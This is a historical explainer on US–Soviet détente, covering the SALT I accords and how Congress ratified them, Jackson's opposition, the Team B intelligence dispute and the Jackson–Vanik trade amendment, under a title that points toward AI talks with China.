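# The American backlash against détente and Soviet arms control, and what it implies for AI talks with China

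## What was détente, and what did it need from American politics?

Détente was the policy of easing tension between the United States and the Soviet Union through summits, arms limits and trade. It lasted from about 1969 to 1979. President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, shaped it on the American side, and Leonid Brezhnev, general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, on the Soviet side. The two governments remained rivals and kept building nuclear weapons. American opponents attacked the policy almost from the start. By 1980 its main trade bargain had collapsed and its second major arms treaty was still unratified. Opponents drew much of their leverage from the parts of détente that a president could not deliver without Congress.

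### Why both sides wanted it

Nixon took office in January 1969 as the American lead in nuclear missiles was disappearing. The United States had added no launchers since 1967, when it had 1,054 land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 656 missiles on submarines. According to the magazine Russian Life (2007), during the arms talks of 1969 to 1972 the Soviet ICBM force grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500, and the number of Soviet submarine launchers quadrupled.

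Nixon had little prospect of matching the Soviet missile buildup. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for defending the arms accords at home, said that the United States could not compete with the Soviet Union in numbers of offensive missiles until 1978, and that Congress would not pay for the full Safeguard missile defence system "under any circumstances". A halt to Soviet building was therefore worth a good deal to Washington, even if it left the Soviet Union ahead in some categories.

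Brezhnev had his own reasons for wanting détente. An arms agreement would put Soviet equality with the United States in writing. Soviet planners also wanted American grain, machinery and credit. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along the Ussuri River in 1969, so Moscow also faced a second hostile power to the east. History Skills' *Détente in the Cold War* recounts how Nixon and Kissinger played on Moscow's fear of China. Kissinger went secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972, three months before going to Moscow.

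Nixon also hoped that the Soviet Union, which armed North Vietnam, would press it to settle the war. This was one use of linkage, the practice of making an agreement on one subject depend on the rival's conduct in another. It worked poorly in Vietnam. On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam launched an all-out offensive against the South. In April American bombers struck Hanoi and the port of Haiphong in response, accidentally hitting four Soviet merchant ships, according to the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018). In May Nixon had Haiphong harbour mined. Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later, which suggests how much the Soviet leadership wanted the summit.

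### What the 1972 summit produced

Nixon and Brezhnev met in Moscow from 22 to 30 May 1972. On 26 May they signed the two accords together called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that had opened in November 1969. They also approved a statement of "Basic Principles" for relations between the two countries, and their governments agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their warships. Kissinger told members of Congress that the arms accords were part of a chain of agreements and a broad understanding about international conduct. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) quoted these remarks against him. Presenting the accords this way made them more attractive in 1972, but it also invited critics to count any later Soviet misconduct, in Africa or the Middle East, as evidence against arms control.

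The ABM Treaty limited anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The reasoning was that a government builds more missiles if it expects its rival to intercept some of them, so limiting defences would remove one motive for expanding its arsenal.

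The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years. Neither side could start building new fixed ICBM launchers, though each could finish those under construction. Each side could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling if it dismantled one older launcher for every new one. The missile figures below come from the State Department's (1972) letter submitting the accords to Nixon, and the bomber figures come from the *Special SALT Briefing Notes*.

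| | United States | Soviet Union | Limit in SALT I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 | No new construction |
| Submarine missile launchers in May 1972, including some under construction | 656 | 740 | Ceilings of 710 (US) and 950 (Soviet), with replacement |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 | These ceilings |
| Heavy bombers | about 450 | about 190 | None |
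| Warheads per missile | Multiple warheads in service | No MIRVs in service | None |

Missile launchers totalled 1,710 for the United States and about 2,358 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet lead of nearly 650. The American advantages were in bombers and MIRVs, which the agreement did not limit. A MIRV is a set of warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target. The Minuteman III programme was to raise the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without adding silos, and each Poseidon submarine missile could carry ten warheads.

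Critics doubted that America's lead in warheads would last. Soviet missiles had more throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry, which limits how many warheads it can deliver. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, put the overall Soviet advantage in payload at four to one. Once Soviet engineers mastered MIRVs, their larger missiles could carry more warheads than American ones. Kissinger's staff expected this objection and wrote in their notes that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs, but the United States could not catch up in numbers of missiles.

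Kissinger, in a *Backchannel Message* from Moscow to his deputy, Alexander Haig, replied that the right comparison was with having no agreement. The United States had no programme that would have added launchers or payload within five years, so the freeze stopped only Soviet construction. This argument is hard to fault for 1972, but it was a weaker guide to later years because the agreement permitted modernisation. The Heritage Foundation noted that the Soviet Union began replacing its SS-11 missile in 1974 with the SS-19, which was more than 60 per cent larger in volume. American negotiators had sought an agreed definition of a "heavy" missile that would have ruled this out. When the Soviet delegation refused, the Americans recorded their own definition in a unilateral statement, which did not bind Moscow.

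The scope of SALT I depended partly on verification, each side's means of checking that the other was keeping the agreement. Each country relied on "national technical means", chiefly photographic satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately conceal weapons from them. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would take up doubtful cases. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. According to the administration's briefing notes, the United States offered to limit the testing and deployment of MIRVs, while the Soviet side wanted to limit production and deployment and refused the on-site inspection that a production limit would need. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) adds that Nixon did not pursue a MIRV ban partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American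 armed services, would not have supported one.

### How an agreement passes through Washington

An American president can sign almost any agreement at a summit, but what happens afterwards depends on the agreement's form. Détente agreements followed four routes.

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can defeat it if all 100 are there. This vote is usually called ratification, although strictly the Senate gives its consent and the president then ratifies. Senators can also attach conditions by simple majority, as the Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* explains, so a majority too small to approve a treaty can still change the terms of approval. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, went to the Senate as a treaty and needed the two-thirds vote.

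An executive agreement is one the president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty. Presidents conclude many of them on their own authority, though under the Case Act of August 1972 the State Department must send Congress the text within sixty days of entry into force. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 forbids the government to commit to limiting American armaments except by treaty or with further legislation. Secretary of State William Rogers recommended a joint resolution for the Interim Agreement, arguing that the agreement was limited in scope and time. A joint resolution needs only a simple majority in each house, but this means the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, must also approve it.

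The trade part of détente required an ordinary statute. The Soviet Union wanted most-favoured-nation status (MFN), which means the ordinary low tariff rates that a country gives most of its trading partners. Congress had ordered those rates withdrawn from the Soviet Union in 1951, and only Congress could restore them. In October 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised MFN, although a majority in either house could refuse it or attach conditions. Soviet buyers also wanted government-backed export credits, which came from the Export-Import Bank, whose powers Congress sets by law.

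The last route was the annual budget. The president needs Congress to pay for weapons, including those that serve as bargaining chips and those promised to sceptics in return for accepting a treaty. A president could stop a weapon more easily. In *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), the Justice Department advised that Nixon could observe the accords before Congress had approved them and could decline to spend money already voted for a missile-defence site in Montana. Congress curtailed the president's power to withhold money in 1974. No president could build weapons that Congress had not funded, so promises of future weapons depended on votes in later years.

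### The votes of 1972

On his return from Moscow, Nixon told Congress that agreements of such importance required a "full partnership" between Congress and the president. According to the Richard Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011), he recalled Woodrow Wilson's failure to bring the United States into the League of Nations at a White House briefing for congressional committees on 15 June. Democrats controlled both chambers, and it was an election year.

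The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August by 88 votes to 2. The two opponents were James Buckley, a New York Conservative who sat with the Republicans, and James Allen, an Alabama Democrat. They thought it immoral to give up an available means of defending the population, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. The House passed the resolution on the Interim Agreement on 18 August by 329 to 7, according to Kreps and colleagues (Voteview's *92nd Congress, House, Vote 566* has 330 to 7). The Senate passed it in September, again by 88 to 2, after adding Jackson's amendment asking for equal limits in the next agreement. The House accepted the amended text by 308 to 4, Nixon signed it on 30 September, and the agreement entered into force on 3 October.

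The margins were so wide for several reasons. Most Democrats favoured arms limits anyway. The accords did not halt any American offensive programme, and Congress was reluctant to buy the defences that Nixon gave up. Kreps and colleagues report that as early as January 1972 the administration was hearing that no more than twenty senators would be opposed.

The remaining danger was on the right, where the Joint Chiefs mattered most because senators who distrusted the Soviet Union looked to them for reassurance. Late in the process, the Chiefs and the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, demanded new weapons in return for their support. The administration agreed to invest in the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber and to increase other defence spending. Laird then told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the country must continue with Trident, the B-1 and a project to defend missile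 silos to keep a realistic deterrent. A critique from the time, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) reprinted, argued that by setting this condition the administration's own defence officials were conceding that the agreements were unsatisfactory by themselves.

Nixon had to concede little. He had asked for extra Trident money before the accords were complete, and Kissinger later said the administration was determined to take these steps anyway. Nixon also had his staff tell hawks, the politicians most inclined to confront the Soviet Union, that the military fully supported him. Haig expected trouble from the Republican right but observed that "they have nowhere else to go". No Republican senator voted against the Interim Agreement.

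Liberals conceded more. Senator Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat, argued in the Congressional Record that arms limits should save taxpayers money immediately, and that restricting missile defences had removed most of the case for new offensive weapons. Hawks eventually had their own complaint. The Heritage Foundation pointed out in 1979 that only one of the three programmes Laird had named, Trident, was still viable when the Interim Agreement ran out in 1977.

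### Timeline, 1969–1988

The SALT II dates follow the Federation of American Scientists' account of that treaty.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1969 | Nixon becomes president |
| November 1969 | The SALT talks begin |
| February 1972 | Nixon visits China |
| May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign SALT I in Moscow |
| October 1972 | The two governments sign a trade agreement that promises MFN |
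| November 1972 | The SALT II talks begin |
| June 1973 | Brezhnev visits the United States |
| August 1974 | Nixon resigns; Gerald Ford succeeds him |
| November 1974 | Ford and Brezhnev agree at Vladivostok on equal ceilings for SALT II |
| January 1975 | Ford signs the Trade Act, with the Jackson–Vanik amendment on emigration |
| August 1975 | Thirty-five states sign the Helsinki Final Act on security and human rights |
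| March 1976 | Ford drops the word "détente" |
| January 1977 | Jimmy Carter becomes president |
| 18 June 1979 | Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II in Vienna |
| December 1979 | Soviet troops invade Afghanistan |
| 3 January 1980 | Carter asks the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II |
| January 1981 | Ronald Reagan becomes president |
| June 1982 | Supporters of a nuclear freeze hold a mass rally in New York |
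| May 1983 | The House passes a freeze resolution |
| November 1983 | American intermediate-range missiles arrive in Europe; Soviet negotiators leave the talks on them |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet at Reykjavik |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty, which abolishes their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range |
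| May 1988 | The Senate approves the INF Treaty, 93–5 |

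## Why did hawkish Democrats turn against détente?

Some Democrats voted for the SALT I accords in 1972 despite disliking them. Henry Jackson voted for both accords, then spent the rest of the decade fighting détente, the policy behind them. He and his allies were Cold War liberals, who wanted generous social programmes at home and military strength abroad, as President Harry Truman had. By 1972 they were losing control of the Democratic Party to opponents of the Vietnam War. They responded by founding their own organisations, and by 1981 many of them were working for Ronald Reagan, a Republican president.

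### Jackson and the equality amendment

Jackson, the son of Norwegian immigrants, was a county prosecutor before he entered Congress in 1941. *Securing Peace* (Atkinson 2012), a sympathetic study, traces his outlook to the 1940s. In April 1945 Jackson visited the Buchenwald concentration camp with a congressional delegation. On a trip to Norway that winter, he heard reports of Soviet conduct that deepened his distrust of Moscow. He later supported NATO and the hydrogen bomb, along with national health insurance.

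During Nixon's first years in office, Jackson was among his most useful allies in the Senate. In December 1968 Nixon offered to make him secretary of defense, but Jackson declined. In 1969 Jackson led the Senate fight for the Safeguard missile defence system, using charts that two young aides, Richard Perle and Paul Wolfowitz, helped prepare. The Senate voted 51 to 49 to keep the full programme. When Jackson ran for re-election in 1970, Nixon told the Republican National Committee not to fund his opponent.

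Jackson had pleaded for the Safeguard missile defence system, and he expected the White House to stand by missile defence in return. In March 1971 Kissinger passed on a warning to Nixon that if they betrayed Jackson on this, "he'll never forgive us". SALT I then cut Safeguard from a planned twelve sites to two. Jackson was furious and at first vowed to oppose the accords, but few senators wanted to vote against arms control in an election year.

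He did not object to arms control as such. In March 1971 he had proposed his own interim deal, under which the United States would stop deploying Minuteman III missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union would stop deploying new ICBMs, including those under construction. He wanted both sides to reduce to equal levels, but the Interim Agreement required neither reductions nor equality.

Perle and Dorothy Fosdick, Jackson's longest-serving foreign policy adviser, responded with an amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Jackson made the amendment a condition of his support for SALT I and hinted that he might also stop supporting the Trident submarine, and the White House gave way. Senators William Fulbright, Edmund Muskie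 and Stuart Symington tried to soften the wording, arguing that the two arsenals were already equal "in a larger sense". The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35.

The amendment had no legal force, and Nixon's press secretary stressed that it was not part of the agreement. But it gave Jackson a test for the next agreement, because any president who signed a treaty with unequal totals would have to explain to Congress why he had ignored its request. In 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to equal ceilings, which met the test on numbers but not on throw-weight.

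Jackson also pursued the officials who had negotiated SALT I. Gerald Smith, who led the delegation and directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later accused him of destroying the careers of State and Defense Department officials. Atkinson considers this a strong accusation but confirms that Jackson blocked the promotions of Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat, and General Royal Allison, who represented the Joint Chiefs. Jackson also gained a say in choosing negotiators, among them his ally General Edward Rowny. Smith left in January 1973. The White House cut the agency's budget by about a third and appointed a new director, Fred Iklé, who was more sceptical of SALT. Wolfowitz soon joined the new staff. Jackson was not solely responsible for the purge, since Nixon had his own reasons to distrust the agency, but the purge removed people who could have defended SALT I from inside the government.

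### Vietnam and the struggle for the party

Symington's career shows how far the party had moved. In the late 1950s he had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1969 he was calling for withdrawal from Vietnam and leading the opposition to Safeguard. Congress as a whole had become more willing to challenge presidents on defence. According to a count that Atkinson cites, the Senate held twelve roll-call votes on defence between the end of the Korean War and 1965. It held hundreds in the late 1960s and the 1970s. In 1971, 36 senators voted to reduce American forces in Europe.

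Jackson opposed a unilateral withdrawal from Vietnam and an end to funding for the war. Antiwar Democrats ran a candidate against him in the 1970 primary in Washington State, but he won easily with the help of independents and Republicans. He did much worse in the 1972 presidential primaries, winning only his home state. New party rules had given young people, minorities and antiwar activists more influence at the national convention. Jackson still stayed in the race to try to stop Senator George McGovern of South Dakota. McGovern wanted deep cuts in defence spending, and in 1948 he had supported Henry Wallace, who ran against Truman on a softer line towards Moscow. Labour leaders rallied to Jackson too late, and McGovern won the nomination in July.

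In November McGovern carried one state out of fifty. Cold War liberals took this as proof that the antiwar wing did not speak for ordinary Democratic voters. The next month some of them founded the Coalition for a Democratic Majority to win the party back. Its organisers included Ben Wattenberg, who had written speeches for President Lyndon Johnson, Norman Podhoretz, the editor of the magazine Commentary, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a political scientist. Jackson and Senator Hubert Humphrey lent their names. The group spent much of its early effort on party rules, but it also set up a foreign policy task force under Eugene Rostow, a former State Department official. In 1974 the task force published an attack on détente. The Coalition never regained control of the party, and Jackson failed again to win its presidential nomination in 1976.

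Around this time people began to call such Democrats "neoconservatives", a word the socialist writer Michael Harrington popularised in 1973 to criticise liberals and former socialists who had moved to the right. It referred at first to their doubts about welfare programmes and their hostility to the student left, and only later to their views on the Soviet Union. Some accepted the label, notably the editor Irving Kristol, but many others went on calling themselves liberals. In the 1970s the word did not yet suggest spreading democracy by force, as it did after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The label fitted Jackson poorly because he never stopped believing in an active government at home.

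Jackson's Senate office trained much of the next generation of hawks. Perle was a protégé of Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist associated with the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Later recruits included Elliott Abrams, Douglas Feith and Frank Gaffney, who all later served in Republican administrations. Unlike most senators, Jackson had aides who could dispute missile numbers with the Pentagon, which helped him challenge presidents of both parties.

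### The argument over détente

Jackson and Kissinger disagreed about whether agreements restrained the Soviet Union. Jackson told newspaper editors in April 1971 that the Kremlin used "confrontation and negotiation together as partners". He argued that the Soviet Union was expanding its arsenal during the talks so it could bargain from strength and pursue its interests abroad. Critics could later also point to the Soviet threat to intervene alone in the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 and to Soviet backing for one side in Angola's civil war in 1975.

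Critics also feared that voters who believed the danger had passed would not pay for new weapons. Paul Nitze, who had served on the SALT I delegation, expected a modest second treaty to weaken support for modernising American forces and so lead to worse agreements later. Carter's advisers instead expected a treaty to help them persuade Congress to pay for modernisation, according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze. Experience with SALT I did not settle the disagreement, since only some of the weapons promised to the Joint Chiefs survived later budgets.

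The moral objection was that détente required American leaders to keep quiet about Soviet repression. In June 1973 Brezhnev had lunch in Washington with 25 members of Congress and told them he could not understand why people thought the superpowers wanted to control other countries. Soviet tanks had crushed a reform movement in Czechoslovakia less than five years earlier, yet Atkinson found that no senator directly challenged him. Jackson, who was not at the lunch, wanted to press Soviet leaders on human rights because their treatment of their own citizens undermined their claim to legitimacy. He was already preparing what became the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied trade to emigration.

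Kissinger replied that the Soviet Union was a permanent power with its own interests, much like the rival states of nineteenth-century Europe that he had studied as a historian. He argued that the United States could not abolish it or safely fight it, so it should stay strong and bargain where it could. Agreements would also give Soviet leaders something to lose if they misbehaved. He thought private pressure achieved more on human rights than public demands did.

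Kissinger responded to Jackson's argument about missile numbers at his confirmation hearings as secretary of state in September 1973. He told senators that equality in every type of missile was unattainable and was not the administration's aim. He said that what mattered was the overall balance, and claimed that the United States was ahead. An unlimited arms race, he argued, would eventually give the Soviet Union the lead. In 1974 he went further and asked reporters what anyone could do with strategic superiority when both arsenals were so large.

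The weak point in Kissinger's case was linkage, because he and Nixon never specified which Soviet actions would lose Moscow which benefits. They therefore had no agreed standard for defending the policy. Kissinger later dated the loss of support for his policy to 1973, when the Middle East war and the treatment of Soviet Jews became political issues. Atkinson rejects this account because Jackson had never accepted détente. Both can be right, since Jackson made up his mind early and events after 1973 persuaded others.

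### Team B

By the mid-1970s the dispute had moved to secret intelligence. Each year the director of central intelligence issued a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, which the American intelligence agencies produced. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, believed these estimates understated the Soviet buildup. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis" by a separate group.

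William Colby, then the director of central intelligence, resisted the board's request. With the unanimous backing of the agency heads, he suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and repeated its request in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described what followed in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

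Two of the three outside panels studied technical questions, including the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third studied Soviet objectives and became famous as "Team B". Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. Wolfowitz attended its first meeting on 18 August, when Pipes hoped to recruit Nitze, according to a CIA memorandum, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Nitze did join. The members had twelve weeks to read the evidence and write a report.

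The panel acknowledged in its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had deliberately picked analysts with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. Its task was to find out whether the same data could support a more alarming conclusion.

Team B mainly criticised government analysts' methods. It argued that they relied on satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which showed what weapons the Soviet Union had but not what they were for, and filled the gap by assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Team B called this error "mirror-imaging". Because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack. Team B preferred to rely on Soviet military writings, Russian history and the overall pattern of Soviet weapons programmes.

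The two sides differed most over what Soviet leaders wanted. Until the mid-1970s, the official estimates described a cautious government that wanted superiority but thought it unrealistic. The 1975 estimate said only that Soviet interest in superiority was an "elusive question". Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were determined to gain as much superiority as they could, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and saw détente and SALT as ways to compete with the United States. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

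Team B's criticism of past estimates had some merit. In the mid-1960s, U.S. intelligence estimators had written that the Soviet Union did not aim to match the United States in long-range missiles, but by 1972 it had more launchers. In 1976 the agencies also admitted that Soviet military spending in 1970 had been about twice what they had thought. That correction supported Team B's case less than it seemed to, because it mainly raised the estimated cost of Soviet weapons, not their number.

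The technical discussions between the panels and the government's analysts went well, but the talks on objectives did not. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to argue with well-known, articulate opponents. Details leaked to the press after Carter's election victory, and The New York Times ran a long story on 26 December. Investigators never identified the source of the leak.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of outside review in principle but concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the panel's findings on Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat close to Jackson, replied that a panel meant to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong needed people who disagreed with them.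 His defence was fair, but choosing members for their disagreement meant that the panel's conclusions were not a neutral second opinion.

The committee denied that Team B had reversed the 1976 estimate, but Team B's influence grew afterwards. Moynihan observed in early 1978 that its view of Soviet aims had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington in about a year.

### What the Soviet records showed

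Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War make it possible to check several of these claims. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. The papers include test results for Soviet missiles.

Accuracy mattered because a warhead has to land very close to a hardened silo to destroy the missile inside. Analysts usually measure accuracy by the radius within which half the warheads fall. In 1974 American analysts estimated this radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs, and after Team B's challenge they generally assumed about 400 metres. Kataev's figures for the same missiles are 650 to 700 metres, so the original estimate already overstated Soviet accuracy and the revision increased the error.

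Similar errors affected later models, and their effects added up. In 1981 American intelligence reported that a Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the silos holding Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached this capability in 1991.

Other claims in Team B's report fared little better.

| What Team B wrote in 1976 | What happened |
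|---|---|
| The Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It built about half that number |
| It might already have deployed new devices for detecting submarines without sound, since their absence was "difficult to understand" | No such working system has come to light |
| Its "large and expanding" economy would not hold back its nuclear forces | Growth slowed, and in 1983 the CIA concluded that spending on new weapons had been nearly flat since 1976 |

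The submarine claim shows the main danger in Team B's method, which is that almost no evidence could have lowered the panel's estimate of the threat. The panel knew that Soviet scientists had spent heavily on detection, so it treated the lack of visible results as a hint that they were hidden.

Claims about Soviet intentions are harder to check than claims about bombers. Podvig found that the Soviet programme focused mainly on surviving an American attack and striking back. Engineers protected missile electronics against radiation and developed mobile launchers, while guided warheads, which would have been valuable in a first strike, never entered service on the missiles of that period. Podvig attributes the scale of the buildup mainly to the arms industry's momentum and the government's inability to restrain it. If he is right, Team B was correct that Soviet leaders did not simply copy American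 thinking, but wrong to see the buildup as a plan to win a nuclear war.

Interviews with former Soviet officials partly support both sides. Nearly all said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. This counts against Team B, which had dismissed Soviet insecurity as largely a myth. But according to a summary on the History News Network, Soviet leaders had not ruled out striking first in a crisis, and American officials came to play down this possibility. On this point, Team B's warning was better founded than the reassuring view it attacked.

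The official forecasts were also wrong after 1976, this time overstating the threat. In 1981 and 1982 American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988 if they ignored the SALT II limits, but Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500. A 1974 forecast, made before the Team B exercise began, had gone as high as 14,000, so Team B does not deserve all the blame.

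The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Garthoff, who later wrote that virtually all of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong. Jackson had blocked Garthoff's promotion, so he was hardly a neutral judge, though the missile data support him on accuracy. The panel still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the panel's report and argued that some of the faults the panel identified persist in American intelligence.

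### The Committee on the Present Danger

Nitze spent 1976 trying to influence the next Democratic president. On 26 July he joined a group of advisers at the home of Jimmy Carter's mother in Plains, Georgia. Paul Warnke, a former colleague from the Defense Department, told Carter that the nuclear balance was not too bad and that a new SALT agreement was the best way to keep it that way. Nitze replied that the trends were "extremely negative" and that within ten years the Soviet Union might be able to survive a nuclear war that the United States could not. Most of the other advisers disagreed with him. Carter later refused to give Nitze a senior post, citing that meeting, and chose Warnke to lead the arms control agency and the SALT II talks. In early 1977, Nitze testified bitterly against Warnke's appointment.

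The Committee on the Present Danger, which Nitze helped to lead, announced itself on 11 November 1976, nine days after Carter's victory. Rostow had begun recruiting for it before the election, so personal resentment does not explain its creation. *The Nitze Scenario* recounts that the committee took its name from a group that had campaigned for higher defence spending in 1950. The new committee's founding statement described a Soviet drive for dominance, backed by an unparalleled military buildup, as the main threat to the United States.

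The committee began with 141 members, Democrats and Republicans. Rostow and several others came from the Coalition for a Democratic Majority. Members also included Lane Kirkland, a senior official of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, and David Packard, a founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard and a former deputy secretary of defense. To protect its reputation, the committee limited each donor to $10,000 a year and refused money from people or companies that depended heavily on defence contracts. It did not need a large budget because its influence came from the experience of its members, who wrote pamphlets, briefed journalists and testified in Congress.

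Ronald Reagan joined the Committee on the Present Danger in 1979, and more than thirty members took posts in his first administration. William Casey became director of central intelligence, and Kirkpatrick became ambassador to the United Nations. Perle became an assistant secretary of defense, Pipes joined the staff of the National Security Council, and Nitze led the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Rostow took charge of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, eight years after the purge there that followed SALT I.

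## How did the Jackson–Vanik amendment tie trade to emigration, and did it work?

The Jackson–Vanik amendment made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on whether Soviet citizens were free to leave. Congress passed it in December 1974 as section 402 of the Trade Act. Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik, an Ohio Democrat, had proposed it two years earlier, chiefly to help Soviet Jews who wanted to move to Israel or the United States. In January 1975 the Soviet government refused the terms and abandoned the trade agreement it had signed with Nixon. Supporters and critics have argued ever since about whether the amendment helped the people who wanted to leave.

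### The trade agreement and the exit tax

On 18 October 1972, American and Soviet officials signed the trade agreement, which promised most-favored-nation (MFN) status. Soviet buyers also gained access to Export-Import Bank credits that year. Yungblyud and Ilyin (2023), in *Debate Around U.S. Foreign Trade Legislation as an Element of Détente*, quote Kissinger's plan to grant trade concessions "in measured doses" when Moscow cooperated. The plan left the president free to decide what counted as cooperation and to adjust the reward privately.

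By then the Soviet government had given Congress a reason to set its own condition. In August 1972 it began charging would-be emigrants for their higher education. Pregelj (2005), in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a survey for Congress's research service, explains that the charge rose with a person's level of education, fell with the years since graduation, and could reach the equivalent of several tens of thousands of dollars. It applied to anyone leaving for a non-socialist country, but most of those people were Jews. In the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Kissinger*, Kissinger later explained the tax as a Soviet attempt to repair relations with Egypt, which had just expelled its Soviet advisers.

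Jackson, Vanik and many cosponsors introduced their legislation in early October, shortly before the two countries signed the trade agreement. Soviet officials stopped collecting the tax within months. The sponsors pressed on because the tax was only one of many obstacles. Applicants could also lose their jobs, wait years for an answer or face prosecution.

### The terms of section 402

Section 402 applies to any "nonmarket economy country" that lacked MFN when the Trade Act became law on 3 January 1975. In practice this meant the communist countries other than Poland and Yugoslavia, which already had it. Under the U.S. Code's *Freedom of emigration in East-West trade*, a country fails the test if it does any of the following:

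- denies its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate
- puts more than a nominal tax on emigration or on the documents it requires
- charges citizens more than a nominal sum because they want to leave.

A country that fails cannot have MFN, American government credits or guarantees, or a new commercial agreement with the United States.

The president can lift these restrictions by reporting to Congress, twice a year, that the country is not violating any of the conditions. If the country still falls short, the president can waive the restrictions by reporting that the waiver will substantially promote free emigration and that the United States has received assurances about the country's future practices. The original waiver power lasted eighteen months, after which the president had to recommend its renewal every year.

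The president can renew a waiver without Congress's approval, but Congress can block the renewal. At first either house could do so alone. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that one-house vetoes were unconstitutional, and in 1990 Congress replaced them with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Since then, opponents have needed two-thirds of both houses to block a renewal if the president vetoes the resolution.

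### The coalition and the votes

The amendment drew support from groups that agreed on little else. Jewish organisations wanted more exit visas, while anti-communists saw the trade agreement as a gift to a hostile power. Jackson thought the agreement was a large enough reward to call for a fundamental concession in return, according to Willkie (1994) in *Why Does MFN Dominate America's China Policy?* Trade unions also supported the amendment. Glenn Watts, president of the Communications Workers of America, said that Americans were not interested in Soviet trade if it cost Russian blood, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ford Criticized for Asking Congress to Revise Trade Restrictions to USSR*.

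Liberals backed the amendment because of human rights. Two of them, Republican Jacob Javits of New York and Democrat Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, negotiated with Kissinger alongside Jackson. The amendment suited liberal senators like them because they could vote for it and still support arms control.

The House attached Vanik's version to the trade bill in December 1973 by 319 votes to 80. The Senate approved Jackson's revised version, which included the waiver, by 88 to 0 on 13 December 1974. The Nation's *We Need to Stop Using Russia as a Political Football* (2017) treats the amendment mainly as an attack on a president weakened by Watergate and as part of Jackson's bid for the presidency. Both motives probably helped the amendment in 1973, but they do not explain a unanimous Senate vote four months after Nixon resigned.

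### The letters of October 1974

The Ford administration considered the House version unacceptable, so Kissinger, by then secretary of state, bargained with the three senators. They would add a waiver if he put in writing what Moscow intended to do about emigration. He and Jackson exchanged letters on 18 October 1974, and the texts appear in *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (1974), from Senator Henry M. Jackson's office.

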